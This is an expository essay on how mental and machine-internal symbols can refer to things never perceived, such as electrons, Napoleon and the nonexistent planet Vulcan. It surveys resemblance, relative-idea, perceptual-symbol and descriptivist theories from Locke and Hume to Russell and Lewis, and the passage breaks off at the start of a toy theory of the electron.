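# How internal symbols refer to things never perceived

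## What it takes for an inner symbol to refer

Reference is the relation between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Words can refer to things, and so can states of mind, even when the thinker has never perceived the thing. A chemistry student can think that electrons are negatively charged, although nobody has seen or touched an electron. A reader of history can think that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, although Napoleon died in 1821. Some nineteenth-century astronomers thought that a planet called Vulcan orbits the Sun inside the path of Mercury, although no such planet exists. Philosophers have long asked what makes a state inside someone's head a thought about electrons, rather than about something else or about nothing. Some now ask the same about states inside computers that learn.

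### Symbols, contents and referents

An internal symbol is an inner state that a mind or machine uses to stand for something. It may be a mental image, a word-like item, a pattern of firing neurons or, in an artificial neural network, a vector (a list of numbers). Its content is what it represents and how it represents it. Its referent is the thing, kind or quantity in the world that it stands for, if there is one.

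A symbol's physical state is distinct from its content. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, calls the physical carrier the vehicle, a term that lets cognitive scientists discuss a brain state without deciding what it represents, or whether it represents anything. Inspecting the vehicle alone will not reveal the referent, because the same symbol can refer to different things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), someone names the hedgehog in the front garden Napoleon, after the French general, so the name now has two referents. Different symbols can also refer to the same thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, yet people had to discover by observation that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Content therefore has to include how a thing is represented as well as the thing itself.

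Many familiar symbols, such as "%" for percent or a red octagon for stop, get their meaning from an agreement among people. Thoughts seem not to depend on such agreements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, since people could think about how to cross a junction before anyone had settled on a sign for it. A state also doesn't refer to something just because an onlooker can learn from it. A forester can work out a tree's age by counting the rings in its stump, but, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads the rings. An internal symbol has to stand for its referent within the system that contains it. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the term "referential grounding" for whatever connects a representation to what it represents, and a theory of reference tries to explain that connection.

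### The observable and the unobservable

An unobservable is something that nobody can perceive with the unaided senses. Electrons are unobservable by almost any definition, but the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1966) pointed out in *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* that philosophers and physicists draw the boundary in different places. Philosophers call a property observable if the senses perceive it directly, such as blue, hard or hot. Physicists also include any magnitude they can measure fairly simply, so they count a temperature of 80 degrees as observable, but not the mass of an electron. If an ammeter's needle points to 5.3, a philosopher might object that we see only the needle and infer the current. The physicist would agree, but reply that the inference is too simple and well established to worry about.

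Carnap thought that neither philosophers nor physicists were misusing the word "observable". He saw a continuum from plain sensation to very elaborate detection, on which people draw a line wherever it suits their purposes. They might draw it differently when deciding whether a man hears his wife's voice over the telephone, or whether a physicist observes a particle by seeing its track in a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), the philosopher's narrow sense excludes both instruments and inference, and it also varies with the observer. Carnap accepted that colour is not an observable property for someone who is colour-blind.

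Grover Maxwell's *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962) argued more forcefully for a continuum between the observable and the unobservable. Seeing becomes gradually less direct as we go from looking through a vacuum to looking through a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong microscope. It would be strange to say that people indoors only infer that it is raining and begin to observe it when they open the window. Objects also form a series, from hydrogen molecules, which are far too small to see, through viruses, which are visible with an electron microscope, to diamonds, which are single molecules large enough to hold. A mutant who could see ultraviolet light would draw the line between observable and unobservable elsewhere. Maxwell concluded that the line's position is an accident of human physiology, present knowledge and available instruments,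 and has no bearing on what exists.

Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims at truth only about what is observable, so his view would suffer most if there were no line between the observable and the unobservable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* reports his rough guide, which is that a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present to us. The boundary can be vague and still have clear cases on either side. A distant large object counts as observable, because we would see it if we were close, while a virus does not. Paul Churchland objected that this distinction rests on the mere accident that humans can change their location but not their size. Van Fraassen answered that the line marks a difference only in the attitude we should take towards theories about things, not in the things themselves.

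So even the chief defender of the line between observable and unobservable things does not think it makes electrons and tables different in kind, and this matters for how words refer to them. Maxwell imagined a scientist named Jones who, before the microscope was invented, explained infection by tiny living things he called "crobes". Jones later saw them through a microscope. If words referred to unobservable things by a wholly special mechanism, "crobes" should have started to refer in a different way once Jones could see them, which is hard to believe. We also don't need a special vocabulary to describe unobservable things. We can define molecules, for example, as particles of matter, too small to be seen even with a microscope, that move rapidly, collide often and make up all gases. Maxwell pointed out that the descriptive words in this definition are all observational, yet it is about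 things no one can observe.

### Ways of being unperceived

A thing can be observable even if a particular thinker has never experienced it. Maxwell had never seen his Aunt Mamie in California, and some Floridians have never seen snow. For a theory of reference, whether a thing is observable in principle therefore matters less than why this thinker hasn't experienced it and what connection the thinker still has to it.

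Electrons are too small to perceive, so no witness has ever told others about seeing one, and nobody could have introduced the word by pointing at one. But electrons are around us now. They move the needles of instruments and leave tracks, and experimenters can crash subatomic particles together and record what happens.

No one can perceive Napoleon now because he lived in the past. Thousands of people did perceive him, and some of them talked and wrote about him, so testimony connects him to present-day readers. But no one can now manipulate him and observe the result. In *Making Prehistory*, Derek Turner treats this as the chief difference between past things and microscopic ones, which scientists can manipulate with technology. He adds that what geologists and palaeontologists know about natural processes often tells them how traces have disappeared, whereas physicists' background knowledge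 often suggests ways to make new evidence. Whether past things are unobservable at all is disputable. The review of *Making Prehistory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that on the received view a dinosaur is observable, since someone in the right place could have observed it. Van Fraassen's guide to observability gives the same result. But no human ever met a dinosaur, and this difference from Napoleon may matter more for reference. The name of a dinosaur species must go back to people who looked at bones rather than to a witness of the living animal.

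Distance is a milder obstacle. A planet circling another star is an ordinary large object, and light or some other signal from it may reach a telescope even though no one can travel there. The difficulty is practical, and a causal connection to the planet may exist all along.

Sometimes a thing is nearby but the thinker lacks the sense needed to perceive it. Someone born blind can talk about scarlet with sighted friends who see it every day. A text-trained model, meaning a language model trained only on text, can perceive almost nothing that its text describes. In such cases, other people do the perceiving, and the thinker or machine receives their language. A theory that ties each symbol to its owner's perceptions will have trouble here even with symbols for colours and dogs, which it can easily explain for a sighted adult.

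With Vulcan, finally, there is nothing to perceive. Astronomers could measure a disturbance in Mercury's orbit, but no planet was causing it, so there was no signal from Vulcan and no witness to it. An explanation that traces a referent's effects to the thinker therefore has no starting point. One answer might still cover all these cases, but explaining how "Napoleon" refers by way of his contemporaries does not by itself explain how "electron" refers, and explaining both would still leave "Vulcan" unexplained.

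### Reference, knowledge and understanding

What fixes a word's reference is separate from how anyone knows that the referent exists. If Jones's crobes were the microbes that he later saw, then his word probably referred to them all along, even while his critics reasonably doubted that crobes existed. Those critics had to understand his claim in order to doubt it. Van Fraassen's position requires that people can understand a claim without believing it, because it allows them to read a physical theory literally, as a set of true or false statements about electrons, and remain agnostic about whether electrons exist. The same is true of historical names. In the talk published as *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, the philosopher Saul Kripke remarked that it makes sense to ask whether Moses, or even Napoleon, really existed.

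Turner's contrast between the past and the tiny concerns knowledge rather than reference. If fossilisation has destroyed most of the evidence about an extinct animal, palaeontologists know less about it than they would like, but their name for it may still refer. Some theories connect knowledge and reference by holding that a thinker can refer to a thing only by having information that singles it out, but that claim needs an argument.

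Reference is a separate question from understanding and consciousness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states of language models refer to things in the world, but they say that having states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on their essay, replied that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. This is a fair point about understanding, which they had already granted, but it is less decisive about reference. The thermometer example rules out only the crudest causal accounts of how a state comes to be about temperature, on which correlation alone is enough. To show that no causal or functional account could work, one would have to examine the others and find where they fail. Stegemann does hold the stronger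 view that no causal relation captures aboutness at all, but that view would count equally against any attempt to explain reference in human brains by their causal relations to the world.

### Four tests for an account of reference

An account of how symbols refer should identify a single referent for each symbol that has one, allow for mistakes about that referent, account for symbols that have no referent, and explain how people can refer to something they know very little about. Martínez lists similar versions of most of these requirements among the constraints that theorists widely accept. The last requirement comes from Kripke's work on names.

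Even in perception, it is hard to explain why a symbol refers to one thing rather than another. When someone looks at a dog, light from the dog forms an image on the retina, the retina sends signals onward, and eventually some inner state occurs. The dog and the retinal image are both causes of that state, so a theory on which symbols refer to their causes must explain why the state refers to the dog. For things the thinker has never perceived, the causal chain is longer and includes more wrong candidates. An electron may be linked to a student's thought by a track in a chamber, a photograph of the track and a textbook. Two centuries of books lie between Napoleon and today's reader, but the reader's thought is about Napoleon, not the books. Likeness does not always identify the referent, since a photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other.

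Simple theories of reference can easily leave no room for error. Martínez describes a toy theory, which he says no one has ever endorsed, on which a representation is about whatever causes it. Suppose a white wall under a hidden red lamp produces the same inner state as a red wall in normal light. On the toy theory, that state means "a red wall, or a white wall under a red lamp", so a viewer who takes the white wall for a red one has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Thoughts about unperceived things usually go wrong in another way, through false beliefs. Carnap recalls that the physicists who first wrote down laws for gas molecules assumed that all the molecules had the same velocity, and later replaced this assumption with a range of velocities. It is natural to say that they had been wrong about molecules. But if "molecule" referred to whatever had that uniform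 velocity, they had been thinking about nothing, and their successors changed the subject instead of correcting them. Beliefs about a real thing can even be almost entirely false. Kripke cites a biblical scholar who held that Jonah was a real man but that the surviving stories about him are substantially false.

Symbols without referents still need content, since the astronomers who looked for Vulcan were looking for something in particular. Martínez gives beliefs about tree spirits as another case. It is also puzzling how such symbols contribute to what people say. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that "Vulcan is smaller than Mercury" seems defective, because it is unclear what would have to be the case for a planet that does not exist to be smaller than one that does. But a person who claims to have had breakfast on Vulcan this morning has apparently said something false, because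 they ate it on Earth. An account of reference should also not supply a referent by luck. In an example from Kripke, the Sherlock Holmes stories happen to be true of one real detective the author knew nothing about, but that man is still not Sherlock Holmes.

Richard Feynman's name illustrates the demand about ignorance. Many people know only that he was a physicist, which is true of many others. Yet someone who has just overheard the name can ask who Feynman is, and the question is about Feynman. Most people's grasp of electrons is not much better. This demand and the one about empty symbols are hard to meet together. If a symbol refers to whatever fits the thinker's beliefs, "Vulcan" is easy to handle because nothing fits, but the person who overheard Feynman's name refers to nobody in particular. If a symbol refers to whatever began the causal chain leading to its use, that person does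 refer to Feynman, but the astronomers' use of "Vulcan" is hard to explain.

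## Mental images and the limits of resemblance

According to the resemblance theory, an older account of reference, an idea represents a thing by being like it. When we think of an absent friend, for example, an image of her face seems to come to mind, and the thought seems to be about her because the image resembles her. The theory is appealing partly because it would let thinkers tell what their thoughts are about by inspecting them, as we can often tell whom a portrait shows. It fits most naturally with a view of the mind that philosophers in Britain developed between 1690 and 1740, although it is doubtful that all of them accepted the theory.

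### Ideas as copies of experience

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, used the word "idea" for whatever the mind is directly aware of when it perceives or thinks. He held that all our ideas come from the senses or from noticing the workings of our own minds. They arrive as simple ideas, such as the white and the cold of a snowball, and the mind combines them into complex ones. Locke thought these simple ideas were enough to form everything people can think about, and compared them to the twenty-four letters from which we make so many words.

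Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* that a word stands in the first place for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. A child who has noticed only the bright yellow of gold means that colour by "gold", and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Someone who has also noticed the metal's weight means something yellow and heavy. Locke knew that speakers suppose their words also stand for other people's ideas and for things as they really are, but he thought it was a misuse of a word to make it stand for anything except one's own ideas. He compared people who use words without having the ideas to parrots. On this view, language can't let people refer to anything that their own ideas don't already refer to. If a student's word "electron" refers to electrons, it must be because some idea in the student's mind does.

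In *Treatise of Human Nature, Book 1* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, the vivid states we have in sensation and emotion, and ideas, their fainter images in thinking. His main principle was that every simple idea first comes from a simple impression that it exactly resembles. He argued that the two always occur in matching pairs and that the impression comes first. We give a child the idea of scarlet by showing the child something scarlet, people born blind have no ideas of colour, and nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. Complex ideas need not copy an earlier impression, so Hume could imagine the New Jerusalem, with its golden pavements and ruby walls, though he had never seen it.

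Hume allowed one exception. He thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue but one would notice a gap if the others were laid out from darkest to lightest, and could imagine the missing shade. Hume considered the case too unusual to make him give up the principle.

On Hume's account, an idea of scarlet is caused by seeing scarlet and also resembles it. His examples always involve both causation and resemblance, so we cannot use them to determine which one makes the idea an idea of scarlet. When we think about things we have never perceived, one can be present without the other. A reader can have an idea that resembles Napoleon without having met him, and electrons can affect people who have nothing in mind that resembles an electron.

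### Picturing very small bodies

Chemistry students think about electrons, which nobody can observe. This is a problem for the view that an idea refers only to things it resembles. On this view, ideas are mental images made from what the senses supplied. An image can resemble only something that has a look, feel, sound, taste or smell, and an electron has none of these. It would follow that nobody has an idea of an electron, so something in the argument must be wrong.

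One reply, suggested by Locke's writings, is that imperceptible things are enough like perceptible ones for an image to resemble both. Locke believed that bodies consist of particles, or corpuscles, too small to perceive. He argued that if you divide a grain of wheat until its parts are too small to perceive, each part must still have solidity, extension, shape and the capacity to move. He called these primary qualities and held that our ideas of them resemble the qualities themselves. He thought that our ideas of secondary qualities, such as colour, warmth and taste, resemble nothing in bodies. Bodies only have the power to produce those ideas in us, which depends on the size, shape and motion of their particles. For example, the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other, but no object feels square to one hand and round to the other.

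A corpuscle has no colour, but it does have a shape, as a billiard ball does. Someone who pictures a tiny ball therefore has an idea that resembles the corpuscle in shape. Maxwell's definition of molecules similarly applies familiar words to something unfamiliar.

But an image cannot easily show how small the ball is, since a picture of a tiny ball would do just as well for a pea. Locke asked his readers to take the smallest speck of dust they had ever seen and say whether, leaving the numbers aside, they had distinct ideas of its 100,000th part and its 1,000,000th part. He admitted that he did not. Hume accepted the same point about a grain of sand. In a chapter of *The New Hume Debate*, edited by Read and Richman (2000), Daniel Flage notes that Hume claimed to have an idea of the grain's thousandth part even though the mental image is no different from the image of the whole grain. Something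 other than the image therefore makes this a thought about a thousandth part.

Colour causes a further problem. In his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley argued that we cannot form an idea of a moving, extended body without also giving it a colour or some other sensible quality. If he was right, every mental picture of a corpuscle includes a quality that Locke thought corpuscles lack. Someone who pictures a corpuscle as a grey ball has to ignore the greyness and treat the roundness as accurate, but they cannot learn to do this from the image itself.

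Electrons are also much stranger than corpuscles. Experiments have found no size or inner parts in the electron, physicists ascribe no surface to it, and its spin is not the rotation of a tiny ball. A mental image of a tiny ball therefore resembles a marble far more than an electron. Yet people who picture electrons as balls are still thinking about electrons, though mistakenly. If their ideas referred to whatever they most resembled, these people would be thinking about marbles, and their ideas would be accurate.

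A better reply for a defender of resemblance is that an image can resemble something with no look or feel by sharing its structure. A chemist's ball-and-stick model of a water molecule shares neither colour nor material with the molecule, but the angle between the sticks matches the arrangement of the atoms. Likewise, the line on a graph of a room's temperature rises when the temperature does, though the graph itself doesn't get warmer. This reply answers the argument as stated and helps explain how a model can be accurate or inaccurate. It does less to settle what the model represents, because many things share any given structure. The line on the graph would also fit a share price that rose and fell in the same pattern.

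### Berkeley's likeness principle

Berkeley thought the defect in Locke's position affected ideas of tables as much as ideas of corpuscles. He held that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", a claim scholars call the likeness principle. If it is true, even the idea of a table's shape cannot resemble a shape that exists outside every mind, and Locke can no longer distinguish ideas that resemble qualities from ideas that do not.

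Berkeley gave little defence of the principle. *Resemblance, Representation and Scepticism* (Bartha 2022) gives several explanations that historians have offered on his behalf. Phillip Cummins thinks that two things can be alike only if they share a property of the same basic kind, and that a quality in a mind and one outside it cannot share such a property. Kenneth Winkler thinks the reason is that we can never compare an idea with an unperceived quality. Todd Ryan holds that, for Berkeley, the mind produces likeness by comparing things. Peter West appeals to the view that ideas have no hidden properties, so nothing about them could make them like something we don't perceive.

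The appeal to comparison is weak on its own, since a photograph can resemble a painting that burned before anyone compared the two. Cummins's explanation raises a problem that remains even if we reject Berkeley's views about mind and matter. When someone imagines a snowball, nothing in their head is white, cold and round, so their inner state can hardly resemble a snowball the way another snowball does. If there is a likeness, it must hold between how the imagined snowball seems and how a real one would seem, or between the structures of the two. Either way, we can't identify the likeness simply by examining the inner state.

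Scholars disagree about what Berkeley wanted to prove with the principle. West (2019) argues in *Removing Rubbish and Laying Foundations* that Berkeley combined it with a second premise, that one thing can represent another only by resembling it, and concluded that an idea can represent only another idea. Anyone who held that we know the world through ideas would then have to give up knowledge of the world. Bartha replies that Berkeley never states the second premise. On his reading, the principle shows only that matter cannot have qualities like the ones we perceive, and leaves open whether an idea could represent something it does not resemble. In *Berkeley's Doctrine of Signs*, edited by Fasko and West (2024), Manuel Fasko argues that, for Berkeley, an idea of the imagination represents an idea of sense if and only if the two have the same nature.

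Whether Locke needed the premise matters more for reference, and his own words suggest he did not. He called our ideas of whiteness and coldness real although nothing in snow resembles them. He wrote that ideas can serve as marks by which we tell things apart whether they are "constant effects" of the things or exact resemblances, as long as the things regularly produce them. Locke, the writer most often associated with resemblance, therefore allowed ideas to stand for qualities without it. His view is close to modern informational theories, which rely on regular connections between a state and what it indicates. But his point is about sensations. A student's idea of an electron is not a sensation that electrons regularly produce, and Locke did not explain how to extend his account to such ideas.

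### Thinking without a likeness

Mental images also fail to represent some visible things. In the sixth of his *Meditations* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes compared a triangle with a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He understood that a triangle has three sides and could also picture them. He understood equally well that a chiliagon has a thousand sides, but could not picture them. Any confused many-sided figure that came to mind would be no different from the one he would picture for a figure with ten thousand sides.

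Locke used a variant of the example, in which two equal lumps of gold or wax are made into bodies of 1,000 and 999 sides. Anyone can reason about how the two differ, for instance that only the first has an even number of sides. But people cannot tell them apart by imagining their shapes, although they can easily do so with a cube and a five-sided figure. Locke concluded that the idea of the number is distinct but the idea of the shape is confused.

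Descartes took the example to show that understanding is a different power from imagination. A defender of images need not concede that much, but the example does show that the image is not what distinguishes the two thoughts. A defender might add that the thinker also has an idea of the number 1,000. If that idea is an image of a thousand things, it is no clearer than the image of the figure. If it is more like the written numeral, it stands for a thousand without resembling a thousand of anything, so its reference does not depend on resemblance.

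The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid attacked the theory more broadly, denying that ideas are objects that stand between the mind and the world. West points out that he did so, like Berkeley, because he thought the theory led inevitably to scepticism. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid also argued that sensations are nothing like the qualities we come to know through them. If a man runs his head hard against a pillar, the pain he feels does not resemble the hardness of the stone. In his later *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, Reid argued that someone who thinks of a centaur is thinking of an animal, half man and half horse. An idea is not an animal, so the person is not thinking of an idea.

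This is a good argument against the view that we think only about our own ideas. It has less force against the view that we think about things by means of images, since a portrait painter also produces a painted canvas in order to show a face. Reid also didn't replace the explanation he rejected. He treated conceiving of a thing as a basic operation of the mind, so he could say that a thought is about a centaur but could not explain what makes it about one.

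### A likeness of Napoleon

Resemblance fails in a different way for historical figures. Artists painted Napoleon from life, so a reader who has seen the paintings can form an image that is a good deal like him, and the difficulties about shape or size don't arise. But the image also resembles many other people, so resemblance alone can't make it an image of Napoleon.

An actor in the right coat and hat may match the reader's image of Napoleon better than Napoleon himself did on most days of his life. The image certainly fits the actor better than it fits Napoleon at the age of ten, but a biography read with that image in mind is still about Napoleon, even in the chapters on his childhood. An image may also be of Napoleon and be a bad likeness. Many people picture him as tiny because of old cartoons, though he was about average height for his time. They are wrong about Napoleon, and they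 could not be if their image were of whichever short general it matched best.

Locke mentions a similar case when explaining why we believe historical reports. He says nobody can seriously doubt that a man named Julius Caesar lived in Rome and won a battle against Pompey, since credible historians report it and nobody contradicts them. He also warns that testimony grows weaker each time it passes from one person to another. His theory of words explains much less well whom the belief is about, because the reader's idea of Caesar is made from materials taken from other men and other battles, and would fit any victorious general equally well.

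Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if God had looked into our minds, he would not have been able to see there whom we were speaking of. A mental picture of one identical twin, like a photograph, fits the other just as well, yet the thought may be about only one of them. The remark applies not only to images that resemble their objects but to anything a mind could have before it, including words. Some philosophers would reply that God might be able to tell whom we meant if he also read our beliefs. The plausibility of that reply depends on how well descriptions can determine whom a thought is about when images cannot.

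Nelson Goodman objected in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance and representation differ logically. Resemblance is symmetric, so if a painting is like the Duke of Wellington, he is like the painting. But the painting represents him and he does not represent it. Everything also resembles itself more than anything else, but very few things represent themselves. Goodman added that a Constable painting of Marlborough Castle, being flat, small and covered with paint, is more like any other picture than it is like the castle, yet it represents the castle.

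These points refute the claim that resemblance is enough for representation, but resemblance may still play a part. One could say that a thing represents what it resembles provided that someone uses it, or takes it, as a likeness. That restores the asymmetry, since we use portraits to show dukes and not the other way round. Bartha considers a version on which the mind must be aware of the likeness, and observes that we would then need to compare the idea with something we never perceive. For an internal symbol, it is also unclear who the user would be. If a further thought about Napoleon makes the image an image of him, we still have to explain how that thought refers to him.

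In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across sand and by chance leaves a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought that most people, on reflection, would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict anything. To extend the point from lines in sand to thoughts, Putnam described people on a planet without trees who find a picture of a tree dropped by a passing spaceship. They don't know what it shows, but they form mental images exactly like our images of trees. Their images represent the strange object in the picture, whatever it is. If the picture came from spilled paint, however, their images would not have even a distant connection to trees, and Putnam concluded that they would not represent trees at all.

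Vulcan is a worse problem for the theory, because resemblance would give an image of this non-existent planet the wrong referent. A nineteenth-century astronomer who pictured Vulcan would have pictured a small dark disc crossing the face of the Sun, which is what Mercury looks like when it passes between us and the Sun. If resemblance fixed reference, the image would refer to Mercury. Resemblance handles a centaur more easily, since Locke described the idea of a centaur as a combination of simple ideas never found together in nature, and an image of one would match nothing.

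### Hume's relative ideas

Hume himself began to explain how we can think about things that none of our ideas resemble. He wrote that if we suppose external objects to be different in kind from anything we perceive, the most we can do is "to form a relative idea of them, without pretending to comprehend the related objects". He did not define "relative idea", so Flage reconstructs its meaning from how other philosophers of the time used the term.

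Reid gives the clearest example. He goes to a university library and asks for the book at press L, shelf 10, number 10. The librarian learns nothing about its author, subject, language or size, but can pick it out from ten thousand others because the librarian knows where the place is and that only one book stands there. In Flage's general form, the thinker has a direct idea of one thing, D, and understands a relation, R. The relative idea is then of whatever stands in relation R to D. Flage compares this to a definite description, a phrase of the form "the so-and-so", which Bertrand Russell analysed.

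The device looks promising for the cases that images could not handle. A physicist can think of an electron as whatever left this track in the chamber. The idea of the track may be an image, and so may the ideas from which the physicist learned what it is for one thing to leave a mark on another, but nothing in the thought has to resemble an electron. The same device would pick out Hume's missing shade of blue as the shade lighter than this one and darker than that one. Flage concedes that this does not solve Hume's own puzzle, because Hume seems to have meant that the man could call up the colour itself, as a simple idea.

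A relative idea can be no clearer than the relation it contains. Locke had said that we have a relative idea of substance, the thing in which a body's qualities exist, as whatever supports those qualities. He knew that this idea had little content, and compared it to the story of an Indian philosopher who said that the world rests on an elephant and the elephant on a tortoise. When asked what held up the tortoise, the philosopher answered "something, he knew not what". Berkeley complained that "support" could not have its ordinary sense here, as when pillars support a building, and that Locke had given it no other.

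Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant to do with relative ideas. He uses the expression only once, and Flage finds just two other clear allusions to it. Even so, it has become important in the dispute over whether Hume was a realist, that is, whether he believed in objects and causal powers beyond our perceptions. Galen Strawson argued in *The Secret Connexion* (1989) that Hume was a realist, and that relative ideas let him refer to such things while denying that we can know their nature. Richman explains in the introduction to the same collection that the dispute depends largely on Hume's remark that we may suppose things we cannot distinctly conceive. Realist readers take supposing something to be a way of having it in mind that requires less than conceiving it. On the traditional reading, a supposed idea that doesn't derive from an impression is either empty or a confusion.

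Flage accepts that Hume allowed for relative ideas but thinks that Strawson relies on them too heavily. One such idea is that of whatever causes this perception and does not resemble it. The cause could be a material object, God (as Berkeley believed), or an event in the brain. There may also be no such cause, since forming a description does not guarantee that anything meets it. Miller (2009), in *Hume on Dreams and Reality*, judges the arguments on both sides inconclusive, and argues from Hume's view of dreams that Hume was an idealist, who thought that only perceptions exist.

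Three short passages are a slim basis for any theory of reference, so Flage's caution about Hume seems right. Flage's objection also applies beyond Hume. "Whatever caused this track" is true of the electron, but also of the radioactive source that emitted it and the technician who switched on the apparatus, so the thinker needs a relation that only one of them has. Hume also had a particular reason to doubt causes that nobody perceives. He thought we learn what causes what by observing that one kind of thing regularly follows another, and we never observe an unperceived object followed by a perception.

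### Perceptual symbols after resemblance

In the late twentieth century some psychologists and philosophers revived the view that thought uses the materials of perception, but not the view that it refers by resemblance. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou set out the most influential version in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). On his account, when someone looks at a chair, attention selects part of the brain's perceptual activity, such as the part that responds to the chair's shape, and memory stores a record of it. Over many encounters these records combine into what Barsalou calls a simulator, a system that can partly re-create the experience of chairs when none is present. Having a concept of a chair, in his view, means having such a simulator.

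Barsalou's symbols differ from Hume's images. They are patterns of neural activity, often unconscious, and they can be sketchy, recording for instance that an object has stripes but not how many. They also include records of movement, emotion and the thinker's own mental operations. Barsalou used the records of mental operations to explain some abstract concepts. For example, someone might hear that there is a balloon above a cloud, simulate the scene, look up and find that the simulation fits. A simulator for truth could develop from many such experiences. Barsalou accepted that likeness does not determine what a symbol refers to, and he gave a large role to the symbol's causal relations and its context.

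The philosopher Jesse Prinz made the separation explicit in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). He agreed with Locke and Hume that all concepts are copies of perceptual states or combinations of such copies. But he rejected resemblance as an account of what concepts refer to and relied instead on an informational theory, adding the condition that a thing of the right kind must have caused the thinker to acquire the concept. The perceptual states need only help the thinker detect the referent, and they can do this indirectly, through an instrument reading or an expert's word. A student's concept of an electron might thus include an image of a small dot with a minus sign, a picture of curved tracks and the sound of the word. On Prinz's theory, the concept can refer to electrons even though none of these resembles one.

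This defeats the argument from unobservables by giving up the claim that an idea refers only to what it resembles. But it also makes perceptual materials much less important to reference. If a reliable connection with electrons makes the student's dot refer to them, an arbitrary inner mark with the same connection would refer to them too. The symbol's origin in perception explains how the student learned it and perhaps how they reason with it, but the symbol refers to electrons because of the connection.

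Edouard Machery, in papers published in 2006 and 2007, questioned whether the evidence shows that concepts are perceptual at all. In a well-known experiment, Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003) asked people to confirm quickly that things have certain properties. People took longer to confirm that cranberries are tart right after confirming that a blender is loud than after a question about another taste, as if they had to switch from simulating a sound to simulating a flavour. Machery replies to findings like this that proponents of amodal symbols, which belong to no particular sense, have long agreed that people also use imagery. Deciding between the theories would require a case in which a specific amodal theory predicts something different. He adds that if some concepts turn out to be perceptual, it does not follow that all are.

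He also pointed to our rough sense of number. Adults can compare the number of dots on a screen with the number of tones in a sequence about as accurately as they can compare two sets of dots, which suggests a representation of quantity that is neither visual nor auditory. A defender of perceptual symbols can answer that a system shared between senses might still count as perceptual, so the dispute depends partly on what "perceptual" means. David Chalmers goes further, arguing that a thinker could in principle have no senses. But if Machery is right and the student's symbol for electrons is amodal, it does not resemble electrons either, and something must still connect it to them.

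## Reference by description

"The oldest person alive in the year 1400" refers to one person, barring a tie, although nobody today has perceived that person or has an image of them. According to descriptivism, a symbol refers in the same way, to whatever fits the descriptions its user associates with it. Hume's relative ideas were an early, rough version of this view. Russell worked out its logic in the early twentieth century, and later philosophers extended the view to whole scientific theories.

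### Acquaintance and description

In *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1911), Russell distinguished two ways of knowing an object. We know a thing by acquaintance when we are directly aware of it. Russell thought we are acquainted with sense-data (the colours, noises and so on that we experience), with universals such as yellow or the relation of coming before, and perhaps with ourselves. He thought we know physical objects and other people's minds only by description. We know a thing by description when we know that exactly one thing has a certain property. Before an election, for example, we know that the candidate with the most votes will win, but not who that is.

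Russell's main example was Otto von Bismarck. If people are acquainted with themselves, Bismarck could use his own name to refer directly to himself. His friends could not use it this way, because they were acquainted only with certain sights and sounds, and thought of him as the man whose body and mind were connected with them. People who know of him from history might think of him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. The description varies from person to person, and even from day to day. According to Russell, people can still discuss Bismarck because all these descriptions apply to the same man, and the truth of what they say depends on him.

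Suppose a student thinks that the first Chancellor of the German Empire was astute. On Russell's analysis, the student thinks that one and only one person was first Chancellor of the German Empire, and that this person was astute. The thought contains concepts, such as that of a chancellor, but neither Bismarck nor an image of him. This analysis fitted Russell's principle that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with everything it is composed of. It also let him explain thoughts about things that do not exist. Someone who denies that the golden mountain exists is denying that exactly one thing is golden and a mountain, not talking about a mountain that lacks existence.

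Russell added that a useful description has to lead back to some particular thing the thinker is acquainted with. We can find out that Bismarck was astute because we have heard or read testimony about him. "The most long-lived of men" must also apply to someone, but we can't learn anything about him beyond what follows from the description.

Descriptions single people out better than images do, since many men looked like Bismarck but only one was the first Chancellor of the German Empire. It is less certain that everyone who can think about Bismarck knows a description that fits only him, and critics of descriptivism have emphasized this problem.

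### Describing several unknowns together

A physicist can describe one unknown thing if she already understands every other word in the description. But a new theory often introduces several words at once, each defined by the others. If we define an electron as a particle with negative charge, and negative charge as the charge that electrons have, our definitions are circular.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a general solution in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), building on work by Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap. His later paper *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) illustrates the idea with a detective who suspects that two unknown people committed a series of murders together. The detective calls them Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher, and supposes that Jack did some of the deeds, Jill did others, and the two were related in a certain way. If one pair of people fits the whole story,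 both names gain referents at once.

Lewis's method needs a distinction between old and new terms. A new term is one that scientists introduce with the theory in question, and an old term is any that they already understood, including words that apply to unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a merit of this distinction that it does not depend on an arbitrary line between what is observable and what is not. Here is a toy theory of the electron, with the new terms in italics:

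1. A heated wire in a vacuum tube gives off *electrons*.
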